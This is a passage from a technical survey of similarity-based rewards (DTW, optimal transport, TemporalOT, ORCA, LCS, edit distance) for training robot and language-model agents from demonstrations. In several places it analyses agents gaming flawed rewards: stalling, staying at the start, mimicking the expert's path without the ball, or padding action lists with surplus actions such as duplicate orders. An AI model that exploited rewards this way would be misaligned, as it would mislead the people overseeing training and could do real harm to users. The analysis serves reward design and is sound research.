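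Order matters much more when a robot arm has to pick something up before carrying it. In *Imitation Learning from Observation with Automatic Discount Scheduling*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) trained an arm with optimal-transport rewards to put a basketball in a basket. The arm swept the ball out of the camera's view and then moved its empty gripper along the expert's path. Most of the later images looked right, and their rewards outweighed the reward lost by not picking up the ball. With the same method but only the first part of the demonstration, the arm quickly learned to grasp.

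Their remedy is to vary the discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. The factor starts low, so early rewards dominate, and rises as the agent follows more of the demonstration.

DTW keeps the order of the points but doesn't reliably reward progress. Suppose the reference still contains only the corners of the triangle, while the agent moves a metre per step. As on the four-point route, the points between corners add 4 metres per side, so the complete walk has a DTW of 12. If an agent walks to b and stands there, the first side adds 4 metres, and matching its last position to both c and the final a adds 8 more. Its DTW is also 12, however long it stands at b. With half-metre steps, the complete walk has a DTW of 24 and the stalled one has 16, so the stalled walk gets the better score.

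Huey and colleagues construct a similar tie on their grid, where the demonstrator can cross several cells at once and the learner can't. Resampling removes the problem for positions, but missing video frames are much harder to fill in. The problem is worse if DTW provides a reward at every step, because a stalled agent receives almost the entire penalty at the end. With the discount factor of 0.9 that Huey and colleagues used for their robot-arm tasks, a penalty 60 steps away shrinks to less than 0.2% of its size.

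Fu and colleagues' solution, TemporalOT, restricts optimal transport to a window. Weight can move between reference item $i$ and agent step $j$ only if $|i - j| \le k$, so a late step cannot match an early frame. They also average the cost of each pairing over a few successive frames to reduce noise. They tested TemporalOT on nine tasks from Meta-World, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm, with two demonstration videos per task. TemporalOT agents succeeded in 61.1% of attempts on average, compared with 27.8% or 35.5% for plain optimal transport, depending on the discount factor, and 35.9% for the method of Liu and colleagues. An agent trained on the true outcome reward succeeded in 20.8% and never succeeded on four of the tasks.

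The window assumes that the agent and expert move at the same speed. If they don't, TemporalOT still rewards the agent for spending an equal share of its time on each expert frame. In another of Huey and colleagues' counterexamples, an agent that spends two steps at each early subgoal and runs out of time earns more than one that finishes.

### Rewarding ordered coverage

Huey and colleagues propose the ORCA (ordered coverage alignment) reward. It treats every frame of the demonstration as a subgoal and estimates how fully the agent has covered the subgoals in order.

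The first step turns each element cost into a closeness between 0 and 1, $P_{t,j} = \exp(-\lambda\, \delta(q_t, r_j))$, where $q_t$ is the agent's state at step $t$, $r_j$ is subgoal $j$ and $\lambda$ sets how fast closeness falls with distance. ORCA then fills in a table much like DTW's. The entry $C_{t,j}$ says how well the agent has covered subgoals 1 to $j$, in order, by step $t$:

$$C_{t,j} = \max\{C_{t-1,j},\; P_{t,j}\, C_{t,j-1}\}.$$

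The first option keeps the coverage the agent already had, so it never loses credit for a subgoal by moving on. The second multiplies the coverage of all earlier subgoals by the agent's present closeness to subgoal $j$. If the agent missed an earlier subgoal, that product stays small even when it stands exactly on subgoal $j$. The reward at step $t$ is

$$C_{t,n-1}\, P_{t,n},$$

the coverage of everything before the last subgoal, multiplied by the agent's closeness to the last subgoal now. Using $C_{t,n}$ instead would let an agent touch the goal once and leave with its reward intact.

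The table shows this calculation for the triangle with $\lambda = 1$, where being one corner away gives a closeness of $e^{-4}$, or about 0.018.

| Step | Copy is at | Coverage of a, b, c | Reward | Backwards walker is at | Coverage of a, b, c | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | a | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | b | 0.018 | 0.0003 | c | 0.018 | 0.0003 |
| 3 | c | 1 | 0.018 | b | 0.018 | 0.0003 |
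| 4 | a | 1 | 1 | a | 0.018 | 0.018 |

Both agents end at a, but the copy receives about 55 times as much reward there. If an agent stalls at b, its reward stays at 0.0003 for as long as it waits.

Huey and colleagues present a proof that moving towards the next subgoal always earns more than staying put. They overlook that such a move can take the agent further from the last subgoal, and that distance also affects the reward. In the table, for example, the copy earns 0.0003 for reaching b at step 2, exactly what it would have earned by waiting at a. On a route that returns to its start, the reward can therefore stay flat for a while before it rises.

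For the main experiment, the researchers took one video for each of ten Meta-World tasks, kept the first fifth at its original speed and played the rest five to ten times faster. An agent's score is the number of steps it spends in a successful state divided by the number the expert spends in one, so an agent that finishes sooner than the expert can score above 1.

| Reward | Average score on ten tasks |
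|---|---|
| DTW | 0.01 |
| Optimal transport | 0.04 |
| TemporalOT | 0.11 |
| Threshold rule | 0.16 |
| ORCA alone | 0.49 |
| TemporalOT for half the training, then ORCA | 0.50 |

The paper highlights ORCA's 4.5-fold gain over TemporalOT, but ORCA's gain over the threshold rule is smaller, at about threefold. This hand-written reward tracks one subgoal at a time and moves on to the next when the agent comes close enough. The rule is crude, but it did better than all three matching methods. This is good evidence for the idea behind ORCA, because the rule also requires the agent to cover the subgoals in order. RoboCLIP, which compares whole videos using a single embedding for each, failed on every task.

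The test was designed to be difficult for TemporalOT, since the distorted videos violate its assumption about speed. With undistorted videos, ORCA averaged 0.57 after TemporalOT pretraining and only 0.33 without pretraining. ORCA alone did better with the distorted videos, perhaps because they have fewer frames and therefore fewer subgoals. Even the pretrained version scored 0.04 or less on three of the ten tasks.

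Pretraining matters because an agent can get partial credit for a subgoal without completing it. In a task where the arm must grasp a stick and push a bottle with it, an agent trained with ORCA alone pushed the bottle directly. Its arm passed close enough to the stick to get partial credit for the early subgoals, then got full credit for the later ones. With pretraining, the agent learned to pick up the stick first, and its score on that task rose from 0.46 to 1.25.

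Pretraining with TemporalOT hurts when TemporalOT performs poorly on its own. In four tasks where a simulated humanoid had to raise or lower its arms without falling over, TemporalOT agents spent an average of 6.6 of 120 steps in a successful state. ORCA agents averaged 62.9 steps when they trained on ORCA throughout and 43.3 when half their training was TemporalOT pretraining. ORCA fails when the demonstration contains a pose the robot physically cannot reach, because the factor for that pose lowers the whole product.

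### DTW with a policy that already works

A DTW reward can do far better than 0.01. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Your Instincts*, use one in T²VLA, a method for improving vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. During this training the model gets no outcome reward and no new demonstrations. It makes eight attempts at a task, and the attempt in which it gave its own actions the highest average probability becomes the reference. The method also keeps the five most confident references from this and earlier rounds. Each attempt's reward depends on its similarity to these references,

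$$\mathrm{Sim}(R, Q) = \frac{1}{1 + \mathrm{DTW}(R, Q) / \max(n, m)},$$

with the element cost taken between gripper movements, and GRPO does the rest.

Chen and colleagues chose DTW over point-by-point Euclidean distance because successful attempts often follow the same path at a different pace. In their example, two trajectories have a similarity of 0.69 when compared point by point and 0.95 with DTW. This shows that the two scores can differ a lot on a good attempt, but not how much worse an agent would become if it trained on the Euclidean score. Their formula also shares a weakness with the nDTW distance. It divides by the length of the longer trajectory, so extra steps that add nothing to the DTW distance raise the similarity.

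On LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks, the method raised one model's average success rate from 91.0% to 97.2% and another's from 57.7% to 81.9%. On five tasks for two-armed robots, success rose from 37.8% to 59.1%. A different method, which trains on true outcomes, reached 99.1% on LIBERO, so an outcome check is still worth using where one exists.

Rewarding the model's confidence directly, without comparing trajectories, worked less well. On LIBERO's long tasks, success rose from 86.5% to about 90% and then fell to around 85%, while the DTW reward raised it to 95.3%. Confidence seems good enough for picking a reference but too erratic to serve as the reward for every attempt.

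Several differences from Huey and colleagues' experiment could explain why DTW works here. The reference is one of the model's own attempts, so its pace is similar. The element cost compares movements instead of images, and each attempt gets one reward for the whole trajectory, so discounting cannot shrink a penalty at the end. The most important difference is probably that the policy already succeeds fairly often. When Chen and colleagues started from models that had seen only one demonstration per task, success rose by about 20 percentage points on the three groups of tasks where it started between 55% and 64%. On the long tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 11.0%.

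### Does the choice of distance matter?

Dong, Omori and Ross (2025, revised 2026), in *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations*, ask how much of this machinery is necessary. They compare optimal transport and TemporalOT with two rules that need no transport plan. Min-Dist rewards each state by its closeness to the nearest expert state anywhere in the demonstration. Seg-Match cuts the demonstration into as many equal segments as the attempt has steps, then compares each step only with the nearest state in its own segment. When both trajectories have the same length, each segment holds one state, so Seg-Match is the same as the point-by-point comparison.

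They tested the rules in offline learning, where the algorithm gets a fixed collection of recorded attempts and can't make new ones, and in online learning, where the agent starts from nothing and makes its own attempts. The table shows averages over the datasets or tasks in each test. IQL and ReBRAC are two offline learning algorithms.

| Reward | Offline, IQL, 23 datasets (normalised score) | Offline, ReBRAC, 9 datasets (normalised score) | Online, 9 Meta-World tasks (success) |
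|---|---|---|---|
| Min-Dist | 52.7 | 84.2 | 0% |
| Optimal transport | 51.5 | 83.6 | 43.5% |
| Seg-Match | 53.3 | 84.3 | 45.9% |
| TemporalOT | 53.0 | 84.3 | 50.0% |
| True task reward | 54.2 | 88.5 | 20.8% |

In offline training, the simple rules perform as well as optimal transport, and the choice of distance hardly matters. The recorded attempts contain decent behaviour and the learning algorithms stay close to it, so a rough ranking is presumably enough. However, as the number of demonstrations grew from 1 to 20, performance declined with Min-Dist and optimal transport but held up with the two rules that account for time, because a state can resemble different stages of different demonstrations.

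Min-Dist fails on every task when the agent learns online. An agent that never leaves its starting position is always close to the expert's first state, so it earns almost the best possible reward. Few recorded attempts consist of standing still, but an agent learning online can easily discover this strategy.

Dong and colleagues conclude that online learning needs a link between the agent's progress in time and the expert's, but their results support a weaker claim. Optimal transport has no such link and still reaches 43.5%. Unlike Min-Dist, it matches the attempt to every part of the demonstration with equal weight, so an agent that stays at the start gets a low reward. Covering the whole demonstration seems essential, and following its order seems useful but not essential.

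The addition may also be smaller than it first appeared. Fu and colleagues found a gap of 26 percentage points between TemporalOT and the better of their two optimal-transport agents. Dong and colleagues found a gap of 6 points with the same learning algorithm and also two demonstrations per task. Seg-Match beats optimal transport on all nine tasks, but on six of them by less than 2 points. Smoothing its rewards over time brings it to 48.8%, almost level with TemporalOT.

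All these tests used demonstrations that matched the agent's speed. A designer with similar demonstrations can start with Seg-Match and lose little. The choice of distance becomes important when the speeds differ, as Huey and colleagues' distorted videos show.

### Element costs between images

Images, unlike positions, have no obvious distance between them. The usual approach is to pass each image through a pretrained network and compare the resulting lists of numbers, called embeddings. The distance between two embeddings is often the cosine distance, which is 0 when they point in the same direction. Liu, Fu, Huey and their colleagues all use ResNet-50, a network trained to classify photographs, in their robot-arm experiments.

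Nothing makes such a network give weight to what matters for the task. The arm that swept the ball away got nearly as much reward for an empty gripper near the basket as for a full one. On a Meta-World task that involves pushing a small object, ORCA scored 0.00 and the threshold rule, which needs only an occasional clear match, scored 0.07. ORCA agents that failed with slowed-down videos usually made the right general movements, but with the gripper slightly out of place. The arm fills much more of the picture than the gap between the gripper and the object does.

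ORCA's formula can amplify this. With $\lambda = 1$, the value Huey and colleagues used, a cosine distance of 0.1 still gives a closeness of 0.90. If an image with the stick and one without it are only that far apart, an agent that skips the stick loses just 10% of its reward.

The humanoid experiments show most clearly that no matching method can make up for a poor embedding. With off-the-shelf networks, training failed whichever matching method the researchers used. They therefore trained their own network on 9,038 images to predict the humanoid's joint positions, and used the distance between predicted positions as the element cost. But when the robot began to fall, the images no longer resembled the training set, so the network predicted an upright body and the reward went up. To correct this, the researchers added another network that detects unfamiliar images and reduces the reward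 for them.

A designer can check an embedding before training by comparing two pairs of frames. The frames in one pair differ only in something essential, such as whether the gripper holds the ball, and those in the other differ only in something trivial, such as a small shift of the arm. If the trivial change has the larger element cost, switching from DTW to ORCA won't help.

### Five test trajectories

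The measure as a whole can be checked in the same way. The table compares five flawed trips round the triangle with an exact copy, with positions recorded only at the corners and the turning point of the detour. The reversed agent walks a-c-b-a, the stalled one waits at b until time runs out, and the truncated one stops at c, ending the attempt. The slowed agent spends two steps at every corner. The detoured agent steps 4 metres outside the triangle from b, comes back and completes the route. The table uses TemporalOT without its averaging over frames and with its window stretched to fit the length of the attempt, as in Huey and colleagues' experiments. For ORCA, every attempt has the same time limit, and an agent that completes the route early waits at the goal.

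| Measure | Reversed | Stalled | Truncated | Slowed | Detoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point by point | Penalised | Penalised | Penalised | Penalised | Penalised |
| CLS | Not penalised | Penalised | Penalised | Not penalised | Penalised |
| Discrete Fréchet | Penalised | Penalised | Penalised | Not penalised | Penalised |
| Optimal transport | Not penalised | Penalised | Penalised | Not penalised | Penalised |
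| DTW | Penalised | Same penalty however long the wait | Penalised | Not penalised | Penalised |
| TemporalOT | Only if the window is narrower than the swap | Penalised | Penalised | Not penalised | Penalised |
| ORCA | Penalised | Penalised | Penalised | Only for lost time | Only for lost time |

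## Choosing a distance for action lists and tool calls

Language-model agents usually act by writing text, such as "open cabinet 2" in a household game. In an office, an agent might call a tool by naming a program and giving it arguments such as an account number or a search term. The distance between two positions in a building can be measured in metres, but there is no such measure for "open cabinet 2" and "open cabinet 3". Opening cabinet 3 is a mistake if the agent knows the cup is in cabinet 2, but either cabinet is a sensible choice if it is still searching. The designer still has to assign a number to the difference between two actions, and then decide how to compare whole lists of them.

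### Element costs between actions

The simplest element cost is 0 if two actions are identical and 1 otherwise. Exact matching needs no tuning and gives an agent little to exploit. It works best when the agent picks from a fixed list of commands, so each action can be written only one way. With free text, if the reference action is "open cabinet 2", then "open the second cabinet" and "go to the garden" both get a cost of 1.

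A graded match gives partial credit. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) trains a tool-using agent with a penalty of 0 for identical calls, 0.5 for the same tool with different arguments, and 1 for different tools. All argument errors get the same penalty, so sending £101 instead of £100 is penalized as much as sending £100,000.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SOLAR-RL*, grade the arguments themselves, with a separate rule for each kind of action on a phone. A click at point $p$ gets the score

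$$\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert p - p^* \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $p^*$ is the expert's click and $\sigma$ sets the tolerance. A click $\sigma$ away scores 0.61, and one three times as far away scores about 0.01. A scroll gets the same kind of score for its starting point, but only if its direction is right. For typed text the score is F1, which combines the share of the agent's text that is in the reference with the share of the reference that the agent typed. Counted in words, "coffee shops near station" scores 0.86 against "coffee near station". System actions such as Back must match exactly.

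These rules grade actions by distance only where distance is meaningful. A click a few pixels off usually hits the same button, but no action lies between Back and Home. It is unknown how much the grading helps, because the ablations compare the whole reward scheme with GRPO on sparse rewards and don't compare graded scores with exact-match scores.

Comparing two commands letter by letter is risky because commands with opposite meanings can have similar spellings. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a reward for producing a target string, $\max(0, 1 - D/N)$, where $D$ is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into the other, and $N$ is the length of the longer string. By this formula, "open cabinet 2" and "open cabinet 3" have a similarity of 0.93, and the opposites "turn on stove"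 and "turn off stove" have a similarity of 0.86.

Embeddings can bring paraphrases closer together. *Improving Medical VQA through Trajectory-Aware Process Supervision* (2026), which trains a model to answer questions about medical images, turns each reasoning step into an embedding and uses DTW to compare the model's steps with reference steps. However, an embedding may capture a sentence's topic but lose the detail that determines whether the sentence is correct.

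Xing, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a small comparison of similarity measures in *Lookahead Tree-Based Rollouts for Enhanced Trajectory-Level Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. Their method makes a model's attempts at a problem more varied by starting new branches where the model is uncertain, letting each run for a few dozen tokens, and dropping those that stay too similar to their parent. They tried four similarity measures on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and tuned the cut-off for each. Accuracy was 74.9% with the longest matching suffix, 74.7% with edit distance, 73.9% with a measure based on common subsequences, and 72.9% with embeddings.

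Embeddings did worst, perhaps because they miss fine logical distinctions, as Xing and colleagues suggest. But the differences are small, and even embeddings beat ordinary sampling, which reached 70.7%. The task was to spot near-duplicates among a model's own attempts, not to reward closeness to an expert. Designers can run the same kind of check on commands as on images. If an embedding places "open cabinet 2" closer to "open cabinet 3" than to "open the second cabinet", it is unsuitable for a task where the choice of cabinet matters.

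### Four ways to compare two lists

Suppose a fridge starts closed and the reference plan has four actions: open fridge, take apple, close fridge, wash apple. A designer can compare an attempt with this plan in several ways using exact matching.

Position-by-position matching measures the fraction of positions in the reference where the attempt has the same action. Prefix matching counts the matching actions before the first mismatch and divides by the length of the reference.

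The longest common subsequence (LCS) is the longest list of actions that both plans contain in the same order, whether or not other actions come between them. An algorithm fills in a table much like the one for DTW. If $L(i,j)$ is the LCS length for the first $i$ actions of the reference and the first $j$ of the attempt, then

$$L(i,j) = \begin{cases} L(i-1,j-1) + 1 & \text{if } r_i = q_j, \\ \max\{L(i-1,j),\; L(i,j-1)\} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

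with zeros along the table's top and left edges. Dividing the last cell by the reference length $n$ gives a score between 0 and 1.

Edit distance is the cheapest way to turn one list into the other by inserting, deleting and replacing actions. Insertions and deletions cost 1 each, and a replacement costs $s(r_i, q_j)$, which can be any of the element costs above:

$$E_{i,j} = \min\{E_{i-1,j-1} + s(r_i, q_j),\; 1 + \min(E_{i,j-1},\, E_{i-1,j})\}.$$

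The first row and column of the edit-distance table count up from zero, because matching an empty list with $j$ actions takes $j$ edits. Edit distance can drop a surplus action for a fixed penalty, whereas DTW has to pair it with some action in the reference.

The next table compares five attempts with the fridge plan, using Elkoussy and Perez's costs for replacements. The last column is 1 minus the edit distance divided by the length of the longer list.

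| Attempt | Clean apple? | Position | Prefix | LCS / $n$ | Edit distance | Edit similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks around first, then follows the plan | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Never opens the fridge | No | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Closes the fridge before taking the apple | No | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Takes a pear instead of the apple | No | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
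| Follows the plan, then opens and closes the fridge twice | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.50 |

Looking around does no harm, but it moves every later action back by one place, so position matching scores the attempt 0, the same as the agent that never opened the fridge and lower than the one that took a pear. Prefix matching fails in the same way. LCS gives the attempt a full score and is the only measure here that ranks both successes above all three failures.

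Edit distance ranks the pear above looking around because the penalty for a wrong argument is only half the penalty for an extra action. A designer who grades arguments should check for this kind of reversal. Raising the penalty for a wrong argument helps, but only up to 2, because beyond that, deleting the wrong action and inserting the right one adds less to the distance than replacing it. If every replacement has a penalty of 2, the edit distance equals $n + m - 2\,\mathrm{LCS}$, where $m$ is the length of the attempt.

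All four measures also penalise a harmless swap, such as looking up two unrelated prices in the opposite order.

Edit distance gives a list of the edits as well as a number. Hashemzadeh, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) used that list to repair training data in *Sub-Goal Distillation*. They asked a language model to divide expert trajectories, some with more than 100 actions, into stages with subgoals. The model sometimes left out actions or added new ones. The researchers aligned its output with the original by edit distance, removed the surplus actions, and asked the model for new subgoals to cover the missing ones. A reward could use the same alignment to penalise only the actions that were wrong.

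### The three rewards compared in training

In *RoboGPT-R1*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested three of these measures as rewards. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on EB-ALFRED, a benchmark in which a model sees a simulated home and plans household tasks. Training the model to copy plans first brought its success rate to 42.00%. They then trained it using GRPO, with a reward that weighted closeness to a reference plan at 0.8 and correct formatting at 0.2. The researchers varied the closeness measure and kept the model, data, training budget and formatting reward the same.

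| Closeness measure | All tasks | Basic tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before GRPO) | 42.00% | 48% | 26% |
| Position by position | 43.67% | 52% | 20% |
| Prefix | 48.33% | 62% | 34% |
| LCS / $n$ | 55.33% | 62% | 50% |

The results follow the pattern of the fridge example. Prefix matching did as well as LCS on basic tasks but fell far behind on long ones. It gives no credit for anything after the first mistake, even if the agent recovers, and a longer plan has more places to make an early mistake. If an agent gets each action right with 90% probability and its errors are independent, its average prefix score is 0.77 for a 4-action plan and 0.40 for a 20-action plan.

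This is one of the few controlled comparisons of list distances as rewards, but it isn't large. Every category score is a multiple of 2%, which is consistent with 50 tasks per category and 300 in all. If so, the LCS reward led to about 35 more solved tasks than position matching, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. Its lead over prefix matching was 21 tasks, which could more easily be chance. The drop on long tasks with position matching is three tasks and may be noise.

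The data mattered about as much as the distance. In the main comparison, GRPO training used a broader set of household plans than the copying stage. When Liu and colleagues used the LCS reward with only the original, narrower data, success rose to just 44.33%. A designer who sees little improvement from LCS may therefore need to add more varied tasks before looking for a better distance.

Most of RoboGPT-R1's gains also did not carry over to a different kind of environment. On EB-Habitat, a benchmark in a different simulator, the trained model succeeded in 22.00% of tasks and the untrained model in 14.67%. More than two thirds of that gain came from the basic tasks. The trained model succeeded in only 10% of long tasks. The researchers compared the three rewards only on EB-ALFRED, so it is unknown whether LCS transfers better or worse than the other two.

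Position matching can still work if the lists are short. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLN-R1*, trained a navigation agent that predicts its next six moves from video, choosing each time between going forward, turning left, turning right and stopping. The reward adds up the exact matches but gives less weight to later ones:

$$R = \sum_{k=0}^{5} \gamma^k \, \mathbb{1}[a_{t+k} = a^*_{t+k}],$$

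where $a^*$ is the expert's move, the bracket is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is below 1. With $\gamma = 0.5$, for example, the first move counts for slightly more than the other five together.

Before this training, the agent succeeded in 24.9% of attempts on R2R routes in unseen buildings. Its success rate was 23.8% after training with a reward for getting the entire answer right, and 25.0% with equal weights for all six moves. Plain position matching therefore made almost no difference, as on EB-ALFRED. The same matching with linearly decaying weights raised the success rate to 28.3%, and with the exponential weights to 30.2%.

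Position matching is probably more forgiving in this task for two reasons. Each training example starts from a recorded point on an expert's route, so a shift in one prediction can't carry over into the next. The moves also repeat a lot. If the expert goes forward twice, turns left and goes forward three times, an agent that turns one move late still matches four of the six positions. In a list of distinct household actions, one extra action would remove every match from that point on.

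### Surplus actions

Dividing LCS by the reference length gives the share of the reference that the attempt contains, so adding actions to an attempt never lowers its score. If an environment has 50 commands, a list that runs through all of them four times contains every possible four-action plan and scores 1.

No sensible training run would end there, because models' output length is limited. A milder version is more likely. If an agent doesn't know whether the reference takes the apple or the pear, it guarantees itself the higher score by taking both. This may be harmless in a kitchen, but an agent that places two orders because it was unsure which one the customer wanted has done real damage.

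Liu and colleagues raise this problem when arguing for LCS, objecting that simple string matching lets a model collect reward by listing more actions, some of which are bound to match. Their reward depends on the order of the actions, which makes accidental matches rarer, but it doesn't penalize length. Their formatting reward doesn't either, because it checks only that each action is valid and well formed.

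DTW with exact matching penalises surplus actions unless they are consecutive repeats. If the reference has one "send payment" and the attempt has two in a row, both match the same reference item, so the second payment adds nothing to the DTW distance, whereas it adds 1 to the edit distance. Tolerating repeats suits robots, which may pause, but is dangerous for tools that change something each time they run.

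A common way to use edit distance is to divide it by the length of the longer list, as in the table's last column. *CostBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether agents find the cheapest series of tool calls, reports this ratio alongside the share of exact copies. Navigation researchers have a version that also requires success. *Success weighted by edit distance* (SED), as *Deep Learning for Embodied Vision Navigation* (2021) defines it, is

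$$\mathrm{SED} = S \cdot \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{ED}(R,Q)}{\max(|R|,|Q|) - 1}\right),$$

where $S$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and $\mathrm{ED}$ compares the moves between successive positions. The denominator subtracts 1 because a path with six positions has five moves.

On the four-point route, the agent that side-stepped by 4 metres made two moves that were not in the reference and gets an SED of 0.6. It would get the same score for a side-step of 40 metres. Ilharco and colleagues point out that SED checks only whether moves match exactly and ignores how far apart the places are, which helps explain why their raters' rankings agreed much more often with SDTW than with SED. This objection matters less for tool calls, which have no physical distance between them.

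Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, penalise surplus text with another formula. They cut an expert's solution into steps, show the model the problem and the expert's steps so far, and ask for the next one. The model first reasons privately, then writes its step. The reward compares only the written step with the expert's:

$$\frac{2M}{T},$$

where $T$ is the combined length of the two texts and $M$ is the length of the parts they share. To find $M$, a program takes the longest unbroken stretch that both texts contain, then searches to the left and right of it for more. Applied to the fridge plan, the formula would give the attempt with four surplus actions 0.67 instead of LCS's perfect score.

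The model always continues from the expert's steps, so an early mistake can't misalign later comparisons, and the whole solution doesn't need to be aligned. The model can also learn from problems it never solves. On competition mathematics, Deng and colleagues found that this training beat both copying the solutions and rewarding correct final answers, and that using it first and then switching to rewarding final answers worked best. They also report gains in software engineering.

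These comparisons are good evidence for rewarding similarity one step at a time, but the formula, like any comparison of characters, can give a wrong answer a high reward. If the expert writes "so x = 12" and the model writes "so x = 13", eight of the nine characters match, and the model receives a reward of 0.89. An outcome reward in the second stage can correct such errors.

### Edit distance as part of a tool-call reward

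Elkoussy and Perez put edit distance to work with two other rewards. Their agent has to follow a written procedure by calling tools that do fixed arithmetic, with names such as "tool_a", so it can't guess the procedure from the names. The reward for an attempt is

$$0.5\,C + 0.25\,A + 0.25\,e^{-d},$$

where $C$ is the weighted share of procedural rules that the attempt obeys, $A$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a wrong one in the right format, and $d$ is the edit distance to the reference trajectory. In their worked example, the reference calls tool_a and then tool_b. The attempt calls tool_a with the wrong argument, inserts a call to tool_c, and then calls tool_b correctly. Its edit distance is 0.5 + 1 + 0 = 1.5, which gives a distance reward of 0.22.

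They used GRPO to train a model with 4 billion parameters on 300 short tasks, with 16 attempts at each task. The next table shows how the model did on tasks outside the training set. The tasks in the last row are longer, with references of up to 50 calls.

| Test tasks | Correct answers before | Correct answers after | Rule score before | Rule score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar procedures, new numbers | 4.8% | 67.5% | 0.564 | 0.850 |
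| Familiar procedures, some with extra calls | 12.0% | 46.0% | 0.619 | 0.769 |
| New procedures | 7.7% | 46.2% | 0.628 | 0.803 |
| Familiar procedures, renamed tools | 23.1% | 61.5% | 0.647 | 0.772 |
| Full benchmark | 13.4% | 57.2% | 0.562 | 0.775 |

The gains on new procedures and renamed tools suggest that the model learned more than a list of calls to copy. The main experiments include no run without the distance term, so we can't tell how much of this is due to edit distance. All three parts of the reward rose during training, with the distance part rising from 0.301 to 0.782.

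The rules also check much of what edit distance measures. Elkoussy and Perez generate them from the reference trajectory, and the rule with the most weight requires the reference's tools to appear in the attempt in the right order, which is the same as requiring LCS$/n$ to be 1 for the tool names. Other rules require the right arguments and the right number of calls to each tool, which penalises surplus calls. Edit distance mainly adds partial credit where a rule gives all or nothing. The ordering rule fails whether one call is missing or ten, while the edit distance keeps falling as the agent gets closer to the reference. A quarter of the reward may be a reasonable share for this partial credit, but the results don't establish that.

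With a raw distance, the exponential reward shrinks quickly as tasks get longer, even if the agent's error rate stays the same. Ilharco and colleagues divide DTW by the length of the reference before applying the exponential, but Elkoussy and Perez use the raw edit distance. Suppose an agent needs one edit for every ten calls. On a 10-call reference, its distance is 1 and its distance reward is 0.37. On a 50-call reference, its distance is 5 and its reward is 0.007, which adds less than 0.002 to the total after multiplication by 0.25.

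If edit distance were the only reward, GRPO's rescaling would scale these tiny differences back up. Here the terms are added before GRPO rescales the total, so the rule and answer terms determine almost all of the result on a long task. This did little harm in the experiment because no training task had more than eight calls, but it would matter to a designer who used the same formula for longer tasks.

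An agent that makes far too many calls gets even less guidance. Before training, the model averaged 50.5 calls per task on the full benchmark. Against a 10-call reference, an attempt with 50 calls has an edit distance of at least 40. Halving the surplus would be a large improvement, but the rewards before and after, $e^{-40}$ and $e^{-20}$, are both practically zero. Dividing the edit distance by the reference length changes these rewards to $e^{-4}$ and $e^{-2}$, or 0.02 and 0.14, a difference the agent can learn from.

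## Building the reward and training on it

After choosing a distance, the designer must decide when to reward the agent, how to combine closeness with success, and how much weight to give each. Most of the examples below use the nDTW score because navigation researchers have published several training runs with it.

### Paying at the end or at every step

The simplest reward is the nDTW score of the complete trajectory, which the agent receives when it stops. Ilharco and colleagues spread the reward over the attempt instead. If $s_t$ is the nDTW score of the agent's first $t$ positions against the whole reference, the reward for the next move is the gain

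$$g_t = s_{t+1} - s_t.$$

Over an attempt with $m$ positions, the gains add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{m-1} (s_{t+1} - s_t) = s_m - s_1,$$

because every score in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The starting score $s_1$ is the same for all attempts at a task, so the total ranks attempts exactly as the final score does.

The table shows the gains on the four-point route for an exact copy and for the agent that side-steps to (4,4).

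| Step | Copy is at | Score so far | Gain | Side-stepper is at | Score so far | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0,0) | 0.14 | | (0,0) | 0.14 | |
| 2 | (4,0) | 0.37 | +0.23 | (4,0) | 0.37 | +0.23 |
| 3 | (8,0) | 0.72 | +0.35 | (4,4) | 0.34 | −0.03 |
| 4 | (12,0) | 1.00 | +0.28 | (4,0) | 0.32 | −0.02 |
| 5 | | | | (8,0) | 0.51 | +0.19 |
| 6 | | | | (12,0) | 0.72 | +0.20 |

The side-stepper loses a little for leaving the route and a little more for coming back. Returning doesn't undo the detour, because the alignment still has to match (4,4) with some reference point. It also has to match the agent's latest position, 8 metres short of the goal, with the last reference point. Waiting a step at (4,4) would have been worse, with a gain of −0.04.

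The negative gain for coming back does little harm if the training method counts later rewards. Many policy-gradient methods weight an action by the sum of the rewards that follow it. With nDTW gains and no discounting, that sum is the final score minus the score just before the action. The step back to (4,0) therefore has a weight of 0.72 − 0.34 = 0.38, before any baseline is subtracted. At (4,0), the mistaken side-step has a weight of 0.35, lower than the 0.63 for going straight on.

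Basic GRPO gives the whole attempt one advantage, so rewarding the gain at each step has the same effect as rewarding only the final score. The gains add up to the final score minus a constant, and the constant disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's mean.

Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Diversity-Driven Robust Vision-and-Language Navigation*, use a compromise. They keep one advantage $\hat{A}$ per attempt but multiply it at each step by

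$$1 + \operatorname{sign}(\hat{A}) \cdot \frac{d_{t-1} - d_t}{L^*},$$

where $d_t$ is the distance to the goal after step $t$ and $L^*$ is the length of the shortest path. In a good attempt, steps towards the goal get more credit. In a bad one, they get less blame. Adding this factor to a reward for success and short paths raised the success rate on R2R in unseen buildings from 81.0% to 81.9%, a small gain. On a winding route, the distance to the goal often rises while the agent is doing the right thing, so the nDTW gain would be a better measure of progress there. Li, Wan and colleagues did not try that.

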